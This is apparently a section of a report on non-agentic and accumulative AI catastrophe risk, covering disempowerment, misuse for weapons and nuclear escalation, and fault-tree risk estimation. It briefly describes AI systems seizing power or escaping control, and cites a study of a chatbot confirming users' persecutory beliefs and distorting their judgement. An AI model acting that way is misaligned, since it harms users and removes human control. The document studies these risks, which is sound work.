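Bales makes a related case in the form of an explicit argument. He calls his model a *polycrisis*, a term for several crises that make one another worse. The model rests on three assumptions about the coming decades: that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent will have unbounded, insatiable goals, which rules out the standard story of a power-seeking machine. The argument then has three premises:

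1. *Harms*: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentration of wealth.
2. *Interaction*: together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. *Catastrophe*: the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The premise about harms is easy to accept, since most of them already exist in some form. The argument depends mostly on the premise that they interact. Bales supports this with a general mechanism by which some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with the others. Inequality can breed unrest that weakens the state. Emergencies use up money and staff, as when Covid left British hospitals with little to spare. Wealthy people who can buy private healthcare and security have less reason to fix what is going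 wrong for everyone else. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

This mechanism is plausible, but harms can also offset each other. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. He leaves out such cases, and most of AI's benefits, because he is studying futures in which things go badly. That is reasonable for a model of how things could fail, and he says explicitly that he is arguing for plausibility, not likelihood. But the model cannot by itself provide a probability. To estimate one, an analyst would have to include the benefits and ask whether AI reduces society's capacity overall.

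The premise about catastrophe is the most speculative, as Bales acknowledges. He describes three possible outcomes. Power could become extremely concentrated in a few states, companies or people. Competition could push institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems, which then pursue measurable targets such as economic output even when this harms what people care about. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, none of these requires society to collapse, and the first two are dangerous because a bad arrangement could be stable.

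### From lost jobs to a deadlier pandemic

It helps to follow one chain of interacting harms from start to finish. The chain below uses Bales's mechanisms but ends with a shock unrelated to AI.

The process begins when companies replace workers with AI. Wages fall for the people who lose out, while the owners of the technology grow richer. Early evidence on this link is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies cover weaker systems than those now in use, so they provide only limited evidence about the 2030s.

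Next, inequality leads to political conflict. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who fail may turn against the system, and they find support among people whose living standards have fallen. Disinformation could make the anger worse, although Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. A government that many people distrust then finds it harder to collect taxes, keep good staff and persuade people to follow its advice.

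Finally, a new virus appears. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) compared 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in one another. Official measures of preparedness did not predict infection rates. The World Health Organization estimates the Covid pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If lost trust made a similar pandemic 10% deadlier, about 1.5 million more people would die.

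That is enough to pass the threshold of one million deaths, which makes this chain more credible than any story that ends in extinction. But AI would be responsible only for the part of the distrust that it caused, and the study of trust found correlations that may not be causal. Every step could also fail to happen. Welfare payments could limit the resentment, displaced workers could find new jobs, and AI might help researchers develop a vaccine sooner. The whole chain is less likely than its least likely step, though many other chains could lead to a similar result.

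Resilience can also decline without any political conflict. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, specialists warned that farms could come to depend on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics. Farmers might then grow fewer crops, use fewer methods and lose some of the local knowledge they would need if the technology failed. These are expert judgements, not measurements. Such a loss would be hard to notice in good years, when farms optimised by AI produce more.

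### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future while the economy grows and nothing collapses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, but not automatically. Some of the pressure on these institutions to serve people is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and exists because the institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them cooperating, whatever its constitution says.

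AI could remove the need for people to take part in the economy, politics and culture. Most people's spending money comes from wages, and their spending influences what companies produce. If machines do most of the work, companies will increasingly cater to whoever owns the machines. In politics, a state that can raise revenue, run its offices and keep order without many people has less reason to listen to them. In culture, AI could produce and circulate much of what people read and watch, so that ideas spread with less human judgement. AI may also respond more effectively than people do to existing bad incentives, such as the reward for holding people's attention.

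The economy, politics and culture can check one another. Voters can regulate companies, for example, and consumers can boycott them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power also buys political influence and shapes culture. If people lost influence in all three areas at once, they could not rely on one to repair the others.

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues use the analogy of *rentier states*, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources. The idea is that a ruler who does not need taxes does not need to bargain with taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about this. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found little sign that dependence on resources makes them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong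 institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on its people for money. But even oil states need human soldiers, police and administrators, and advanced AI might replace those too. The analogy therefore gives the argument modest support, and it is of little use for judging what would happen in a state that needs almost none of its people.

The severity of disempowerment depends on what people lose. In *relative* disempowerment, their share of influence shrinks, though they may live more comfortably than before. In *absolute* disempowerment, they cannot secure even basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a path to the absolute version in which AI becomes capable, spreads widely, displaces workers, and leaves people unable to pay for necessities. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose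 every realistic means of regaining their influence. Evidence that AI is taking jobs would therefore show at most the beginning of such a process.

### Where AI objectives come back in

Most of this qualifies as a non-agentic pathway. A company that replaces its staff because its rivals have done so, or a ministry that automates decisions about benefits, can use software with no objectives of its own. Kulveit and colleagues state that the effect does not require AI systems to act as agents. But they also describe AI systems that own resources or pursue their own ends, and those scenarios belong with the risks from goal-directed AI.

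The difference matters most for the claim that *all* of humanity could lose influence. If AI systems only manage property for human owners, the owners still have power. That may be terrible for everyone else, but it is closer to rule by a small elite than to the disempowerment of the species. For the owners to lose control too, something would have to stop them from changing course. AI systems with aims of their own might resist, or competition might be so fierce that anyone who paused would be ruined, which could happen even if the AI systems had no aims. The claim therefore holds for non-agentic AI only if competition is extreme, lasting, and impossible to end by agreement.

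In his third ending, Bales relaxes his assumption about insatiable agents and argues that AI systems could seize power more easily in a society already in crisis, partly because people would already have given them so much power. Social harms would then raise the probability of a catastrophe that still requires AI agency. An analyst comparing the two classes of risk should count this ending once, under goal-directed AI, but give work on social harms some credit for making it less likely.

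In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of erosion precede an attack on power grids. The erosion requires no AI agency. The attackers use networks of hijacked devices that can act with some independence, but a person could have ordered the attack, which would make it a case of people using AI as a weapon.

### Do societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for modelling only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, societies slide towards disaster with little opposition, whereas real ones protest, go on strike, pass laws and sometimes revolt. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He adds that the workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may find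 it easier to organise. A single worldwide path is also unlikely, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over companies could each slow or redirect the process.

The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and she acknowledges that researchers do not yet know when corrective feedback would stop working. But she does not explain why the recoveries would keep falling short.

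The forum essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* offers one possible explanation of why people might not stop a problem even after it became serious. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. HIV, for instance, attacks the immune system, and patients then die of infections that would otherwise be minor. The essay divides a society's capacity to respond into three parts. Disinformation weakens its ability to work out what is wrong, the loss of skilled officials weakens its ability to act, and polarisation weakens its ability to get people to cooperate. Past a critical threshold, which may come long before the worst harm, people can no longer regain control without outside help.

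The essay makes the hypothesis more coherent but gives no reason to think that spirals usually prevail. It gives examples but does not count the cases in which a city drove out organised crime or a country became less polarised. By its own account, it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. AI could also strengthen each of these capacities, for example by detecting cyberattacks or helping officials work faster.

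Jedlička's historical examples are ambiguous. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and Parliament made breaking certain machines punishable by death. Workers' conditions improved over the following decades through trade unions, factory laws and a wider right to vote, and much of their bargaining power came from employers' need for their labour. Hollywood writers had the same kind of bargaining power when they won limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike, because studios could not make shows without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose this power.

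The objection that people will adapt is therefore stronger against slow erosion than against a world in which AI has already replaced most work. But people would have years of bargaining power before that point, and they could use it to secure rights and income that do not depend on having a job. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that failed to adapt are not around to serve as examples. He also expects that resistance could turn violent, so adaptation might be dangerous too.

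### Would a collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can become global within weeks, as Covid did. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last.

When the palace states of Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries. They later surpassed what they had lost, but they took their new alphabet from the Phoenicians, neighbours who still knew how to write. After a worldwide collapse there might be no such neighbour. Survivors would still have libraries, tools and billions of tonnes of refined metal, which the Greeks of the time did not. This suggests that even a global collapse would more probably set humanity back by generations or centuries than permanently, though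 no precedent comes close to a collapse on that scale.

Permanence is easier to explain if society holds together. Bales suggests that elites who benefit from a bad arrangement would have little reason to change it, that any group that stopped using AI would fall behind others, and that people who had lost the relevant skills might not understand what had gone wrong. These obstacles could last a long time, but they would not necessarily be permanent. Past regimes that looked secure have fallen when their elites quarrelled or their economies failed. Anyone arguing for permanence would need to show why that could no longer happen.

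### Could evidence count against it?

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to refute. If nothing terrible happens, its supporters can say that the threshold still lies ahead, and if something does, almost any earlier harm could count as a cause. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the model is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring of warning signs. But she leaves the main tools for later work, including the thresholds themselves, methods for quantifying the risk, and computer simulations.

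In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain why evidence of accumulative harm is difficult to collect. A slow change in someone's judgement doesn't leave a record that anyone can inspect, as a dangerous answer from a chatbot does. Causes are hard to separate, since loneliness may itself lead people to use chatbots more. Averages can also hide opposite effects. In one study of adolescents that they cite, social media use was associated with better moods for some and worse moods for others. They stress that heavy use of AI is not in itself evidence of harm, and they argue that uncertainty should lead to better studies, not automatically to a lower priority. That is sensible advice for planning research, but it does not justify assigning the risk a high probability in the meantime.

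*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant dataset so far. It used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending such messages.

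In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. The higher ratings are perhaps the most important finding for the accumulative hypothesis, because they suggest a feedback loop in which companies that train their models on users' immediate approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

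The study measured the potential for harm to individuals, mostly without observing what they did next, and did not measure whether institutions had become less responsive to people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how harm to individuals might connect to less responsive institutions, though nobody has yet tested that link. Before AI replaces workers outright, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If their joint output reflects their values less faithfully, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want.

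Researchers could make the hypothesis testable by breaking it into claims about particular shocks. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) notes that resilience is always resilience *to* something, and it covers only risks from AI agents so that it can define measurable indicators. Researchers could ask whether regions that adopt AI faster take longer to restore services after comparable storms or cyberattacks, allowing for differences in wealth. For gradual disempowerment, they could track whether governments that depend less on taxing wages become less responsive to voters. If AI spread quickly for a decade and recovery times did not lengthen, that would count against the hypothesis, provided its supporters had said beforehand how much erosion they expected and by when.

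## Account for people who use AI as a tool

Many of the more direct routes from AI to mass death begin with a person. The attack on power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario might be an example. Someone who wants power or fears an enemy can use an AI system to do more than they could alone, and the system needs no objectives of its own because the person already has them.

### People can do the planning

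Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI requires a single system to have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. But people already make long-term plans and understand the value of power, so a catastrophe might require AI to supply only the advanced capability.

A change to a well-known thought experiment shows how. In the original, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a very capable AI system has the sole goal of making paperclips. It works out that it could make more by converting all available matter, including people, and it does so. Now suppose the system keeps its extraordinary skills but can't plan strategically and has no grasp of power. Left alone, it would make paperclips until someone switched it off. A person who wanted to rule could supply what it lacks:

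1. The person breaks a plan for gaining power into steps that the system can carry out.
2. At critical moments, the person decides whether to act, wait or hide.
3. The person shields the system from detection and interference.
4. As their power grows, the person deploys the system more widely.

Everyone else ends up dead or permanently powerless, much as in the original. The person at the top can still influence the future, but the rest of humanity no longer can, so this is an existential catastrophe.

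Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a real example on a far smaller scale. The worm had no aims, and its makers spent years on intelligence and planning. But it damaged only one facility, and the thought experiment doesn't explain how someone could go from that to ruling the world. The thought experiment also assumes that the system's skills are useful for gaining power, which is true of hacking but hardly of making paperclips.

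The example also supports a claim about timing, though that claim is now much weaker. If AI systems became highly capable long before they could plan, catastrophes directed by people would become possible first and deserve attention first. That sequence was easier to believe in when the best-known systems only answered questions, but companies now sell systems that are both highly capable and able to plan. The rest of the argument holds, because a system that plans very well for a user still has no objectives of its own.

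### Do the person and the machine form an agent?

The person and the machine together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, so the pair poses the danger he describes, with the work divided differently. But the same measures may not prevent both forms of the danger.

Governments have long experience using laws, police work, treaties and limits on access to control what people do. Keeping a machine from developing dangerous aims is largely a technical problem, and solving it could make misuse easier, since an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one. Preventing misuse and preventing dangerous aims overlap when developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals offer little protection against a government that owns the model and can train them away.

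People who use an AI system to cause harm can also be easier to detect than a system scheming on its own. They have to communicate with the system, and they usually buy equipment, move money and recruit helpers. Investigators know how to look for such traces, whereas a machine's own scheming might leave none outside the machine. This advantage is limited, however, since the Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for well over a decade after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

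The last difference is scale. One person can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to systems with their own aims. This is the weakest of the replies, because every improvement in how well systems work unsupervised lets one person direct more of them.

AI could add to the dangers people already pose with other technologies. It is unusual in that one model can help with hacking, propaganda and weapons research, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas enriched uranium can't be copied. Some object that AI adds nothing new because all powerful technologies are dangerous in the wrong hands, but how much danger it adds depends on the type of misuse.

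### Weapons

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin identifies biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term concerns because they depend heavily on software, could do great damage, and may become available to many more people. The experimental evidence is better for the biological risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Of these participants, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading chatbots of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a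 difference that was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with chatbots also tended to get further before they stopped. Judging by this trial, mid-2025 models probably didn't transform what novices could do, but they may have helped somewhat.

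The chatbots helped less than most forecasters had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the chatbot group would succeed, and the virologists' median was 40%. After learning the result, the group only slightly lowered its estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people. They expected about 7% of the chatbot group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

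That forecast may be too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. This advice may have caused many failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Several of the mistakes no longer occur with 2026 models, so a new trial could find a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Laboratory work is still an obstacle, but it is no longer clear how large.

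Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI's help for experts matters more and will come first. This is plausible, since a trained biologist already has the practical skills and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research before Anthropic blocked them. The cases show that trained people bring sensitive work to chatbots, but they don't show that any of these people meant harm or gained much from the help.

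The trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, complete the whole process and avoid arrest. But even a tiny group could kill a million people by releasing a contagious disease. Null results with novices lower the estimated probability of such an attack, but not the estimate of how bad it would be.

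### Nuclear warning and decisions

AI could help start a nuclear war even if nobody wants a catastrophe. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that this could happen even if armed forces kept AI out of their nuclear systems. Countries often use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both kinds of attack. If an enemy used AI to disable one during a conventional war, the United States might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

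AI could also shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves only minutes to respond to a warning. Software that analyses sensor data faster could in principle give leaders longer to think, but they may lose that time if both sides also use AI to move and strike faster. The danger is greatest for countries that, like Russia and the United States, can launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. France has no such policy, and China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, so they have more time to discover that an alarm is false.

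Software can mislead commanders as well. This includes systems that recommend strikes and those that only summarise events or predict the enemy's next move, since these also shape what people believe. Users tend to accept a computer's output without scrutiny, a habit known as *automation bias*, and they find it harder to object when time is short or they can't see how the system reached its answer. SIPRI adds that software is good at predicting where a missile will land but poor at judging what an enemy intends.

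On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to make a judgement of that kind. He was on duty at an early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

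A different report from Petrov might not have led to war, since his superiors would have had to believe it too. A better automated system might also have recognised the reflections, so the case doesn't show that automation always makes matters worse. But an officer who has watched a machine give the right answer for years has less reason to doubt it when it is wrong. Consulting a language model might not help. SIPRI cites an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models often escalated fictional crises.

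These mechanisms are credible, but they do not show how much AI raises the probability of nuclear war, and an estimate of AI risk should include only that increase. The increase probably differs between countries. SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain able to survive a first strike in the near term, while smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become easier to find and destroy. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles would take little time to fly between them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the two countries fought for several days in May 2025 and that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

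Governments have responded mainly with promises. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have promised human control over actions critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some explicit statement of this kind.

Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept rules from others. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine, according to the United Nations.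 American delegates objected to a related resolution on military AI because they saw it as a step towards centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2026 the five-yearly conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended without agreement, after negotiators had dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from the draft, InDepthNews reports.

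Most recently, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Perry World House is nevertheless hopeful that countries can agree on AI and nuclear weapons more easily than on other nuclear questions.

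A promise that a person will make the final decision is useful, but it addresses only the last step. A president who alone decides whether to launch can still rely on a false warning or a misleading summary. The British and French wording addresses this problem more directly. SIPRI suggests more practical protections, such as requiring several people to authorise a launch, checking warnings against independent sources, and training officers to challenge a system's recommendations.

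### Entrenched rule

Rulers have always needed other people to keep them in power. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of about 16 million. If software could do the listening and reading, and machines could do the policing, a much smaller group, or in the extreme case one person, could control the same population.

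Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Obedient machines would have removed that obstacle. A ruler who could not realistically be overthrown could also treat people far worse than most dictators dare to.

Economic inequality alone would not produce such a regime. Even if AI made most people's labour nearly worthless, they could still vote to share the gains, and a richer world could afford to be generous. Inequality becomes dangerous when it helps a few people capture the political system and remove that option. Persuasive AI could help them do this. Developers can collect plenty of data on what changes people's minds, and human psychology changes slowly, so a fairly narrow system might learn to manipulate people well. Politicians would be the most valuable targets,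 which gives them a strong motive to ban the crudest methods quickly. Mass propaganda would be harder to stop and could help a would-be dictator justify emergency powers.

Martin rates permanent totalitarianism as moderately to highly severe but not very plausible, because totalitarian states are rare and AI seems more likely to make governments somewhat more authoritarian. His ratings are first impressions, but his doubt is reasonable because a permanent regime would have to defeat or outlast every rival state. It would also face succession disputes and betrayal by the few people who control the machines.

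A regime of this kind might kill relatively few people once it was secure, but it might also permanently destroy humanity's prospects. An analyst who defines a catastrophe as one million deaths could leave it out. It still belongs in an estimate of existential catastrophe, whatever its death toll.

### Count each case once

Martin uses *misuse* to mean catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions and not from AI systems defying their operators. He includes wars, dictatorships, new weapons, cascading infrastructure failures and social decay. Other writers classify many of the same cases as risks from non-agentic AI, because they could happen without an AI that has its own goals. Either classification is reasonable, since the first helps when deciding who should have access to a model and the second when comparing these risks with those from goal-directed AI.

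Adding an estimate from the literature on misuse to one from the literature on non-agentic AI counts the catastrophes that fit both descriptions twice. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the probability of a misuse catastrophe at 3% and of a catastrophe from non-agentic AI at 4%, and that catastrophes that fit both descriptions account for 2 percentage points of each. The probability of at least one of the two is then 3% + 4% − 2% = 5%, not 7%.

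The safest method is to assign each scenario to one heading before estimating anything. Here, harm from people who use AI as a tool counts as non-agentic, and "misuse" is a label within that class. A nuclear war that follows a false alarm gets one entry, even if it could also be called an accident or a structural failure. If a dictator's machines begin to pursue aims he never gave them, and the catastrophe depends on those aims, the scenario moves from the non-agentic total to goal-directed AI. A remedy can still count under both headings. For example, stronger security around a powerful model could stop a thief from using it as a weapon and make it harder for the model to escape.

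## Estimate probability and expected loss

Ranking a possible catastrophe against other problems requires knowing how it could happen and estimating its expected loss, which is each possible outcome's probability times its harm, added together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the estimate into three parts: how often a chain of harmful events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it then does.

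In this invented example, ten companies operate the electricity grids of a large region, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. All ten use the same AI model, from one supplier, to predict demand and set the output of power stations. The model has no objectives of its own.

People who manage risks often have to work with rough, contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, to answer the objection that AI has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate probabilities. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Having to decide without such data is a good reason to make an estimate but not to trust it, and much of the work is finding out how wrong it could be.

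### Define the event, the exposure and the period

"The operators fail" is too vague to have a probability. In the example, an operator fails if most of its customers lose power for at least a day. The population at risk is the region's 400 million people, and the period is one year.

Small changes in how an event is defined can change its probability enormously. Suppose for the moment that the ten operators' failures are unrelated and that each operator has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all ten fail at some point in the same year is then 1% to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. The chance that all ten fail on the same day that year, which is the only way the whole region would black out at once, is about 10⁻⁴³.

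The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but leaves open which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that this is a practical problem for regulators and compares it to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecaster may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Similarly, a company could report the chance that one interaction with its system causes harm, or the chance that at least one interaction does so during the year. If one interaction in a billion is harmful and people have ten billion a year, the first figure is negligible and the second is above 99.99%.

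The Act leaves some of the risk assessment to the companies, so they have a reason to choose whichever definition suits them. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and suggest requiring estimates under several definitions. For a catastrophe, the most useful definition covers everyone exposed over a year, because a planner needs to know whether the disaster will happen at all.

The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the period considered. A yearly probability of 0.1% amounts to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century if it stays constant. It probably won't stay constant with a technology that changes as fast as AI, so an estimate for next year is weak evidence about the risk in 2060.

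### Draw a fault tree

A *fault tree* starts from the outcome and works backwards to its causes. If several causes must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; if any one would be enough, the analyst adds them and subtracts any overlap. An *event tree* starts from a first fault and works forwards to its possible consequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes both techniques from the nuclear and aerospace industries and recommends using them together, because working backwards from a harm can reveal causes that people miss when working forwards.

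In the example, all ten operators can go down together in two ways. Ten unrelated failures could coincide, or a single cause could stop all of them. The obvious single cause is the AI model, and the branch for it has four steps:

1. During the year, the supplier releases an update with a serious fault (20%).
2. The supplier's tests miss the fault (10%).
3. All ten operators install the update before anyone notices (25%).
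4. Staff cannot keep the grids running by hand (20%).

Multiplying the four percentages gives 0.1% a year. Each one after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose staff lose control of the grid in only 2% of drills. Using that figure for the last step would make the answer ten times too low, because in a drill only one operator is in trouble and its neighbours can help.

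Murray and colleagues see some advantages in splitting a step into smaller ones, since a narrow step is easier to estimate and to match with a test of what an AI system can do. But each split leaves out other ways of reaching the same point, and experts who picture different mechanisms may give estimates that don't fit any one coherent scenario. Splitting also tends to lower the estimate. If an analyst divides a step into five parts and cautiously gives each a 70% chance, the estimate for the whole step falls to 17%, even though nothing about the step itself has changed. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when there are data on how often it happens but not on how it happens.

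They also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of incidents to compare against.

The pathway modelling in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* produces flowcharts of causes but doesn't quantify them. The flowcharts make good first drafts of a fault tree. The method also separates linear pathways from non-linear ones, in which effects feed back on their causes. Grids are non-linear because when one operator fails, its neighbours lose supplies they were counting on and may fail too, which puts more strain on the rest. A fault tree has no loops, so the analyst must either include the feedback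 in the probability of a single branch or simulate the grid separately.

Slow, diffuse harm fits even less well. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for risks that build up through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Some accumulative risk can still enter a tree as a change to one branch. If years of automation leave control-room staff out of practice, the chance that they can't run the grids by hand might rise from 20% to 40%, which would double the probability of a joint failure. This works only if the analyst can name the final shock, so a gradual collapse with no particular trigger has no obvious place in the tree.

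For many branches, a precise percentage would suggest more certainty than assessors have. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose from nine likelihood bands, from better than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, and six levels of severity. Their workbook reports the highest risk level that any scenario reaches, and keeps the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. This is a cautious way to decide what to investigate, but it does not produce an expected loss. Taking the highest estimate biases the result upwards, and reporting only the worst scenario leaves out many smaller ones whose combined expected loss could be greater.

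### Look for common causes

The other branch of the tree, in which ten unrelated failures coincide within a year, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a year would be about seven billion times the age of the universe. An analyst who considered only this branch would conclude that having ten operators makes the region perfectly safe.

But suppose that a tenth of each operator's failures come from one cause that stops all ten. The probability of a joint failure is then a tenth of 1%, or 0.1% a year, which is 10¹⁷ times higher. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta (β). If p is each operator's yearly chance of failing, then approximately:

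P(all ten fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)¹⁰

With these numbers the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible. Even if only one failure in a million had a shared cause, the first term would be 10⁻⁸, still a trillion times the second. An eleventh operator using the same model would make the second term about a hundred times smaller but would not change the first. Reducing the first term would require a different model or a way of running the grid without one. A different model might help less than expected, since language models from separate companies often make the same mistakes.

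AI can make every grid operator more reliable while making a regional blackout more likely. Suppose that with their old software, each operator had a 2% chance of failing in a year, and 2% of failures had a shared cause, so the probability of a joint failure was 0.04%. If they all switch to the same AI model, ordinary failures fall by half, but the probability of a joint failure rises to 0.1%. The operators would probably see only improvement in their own records.

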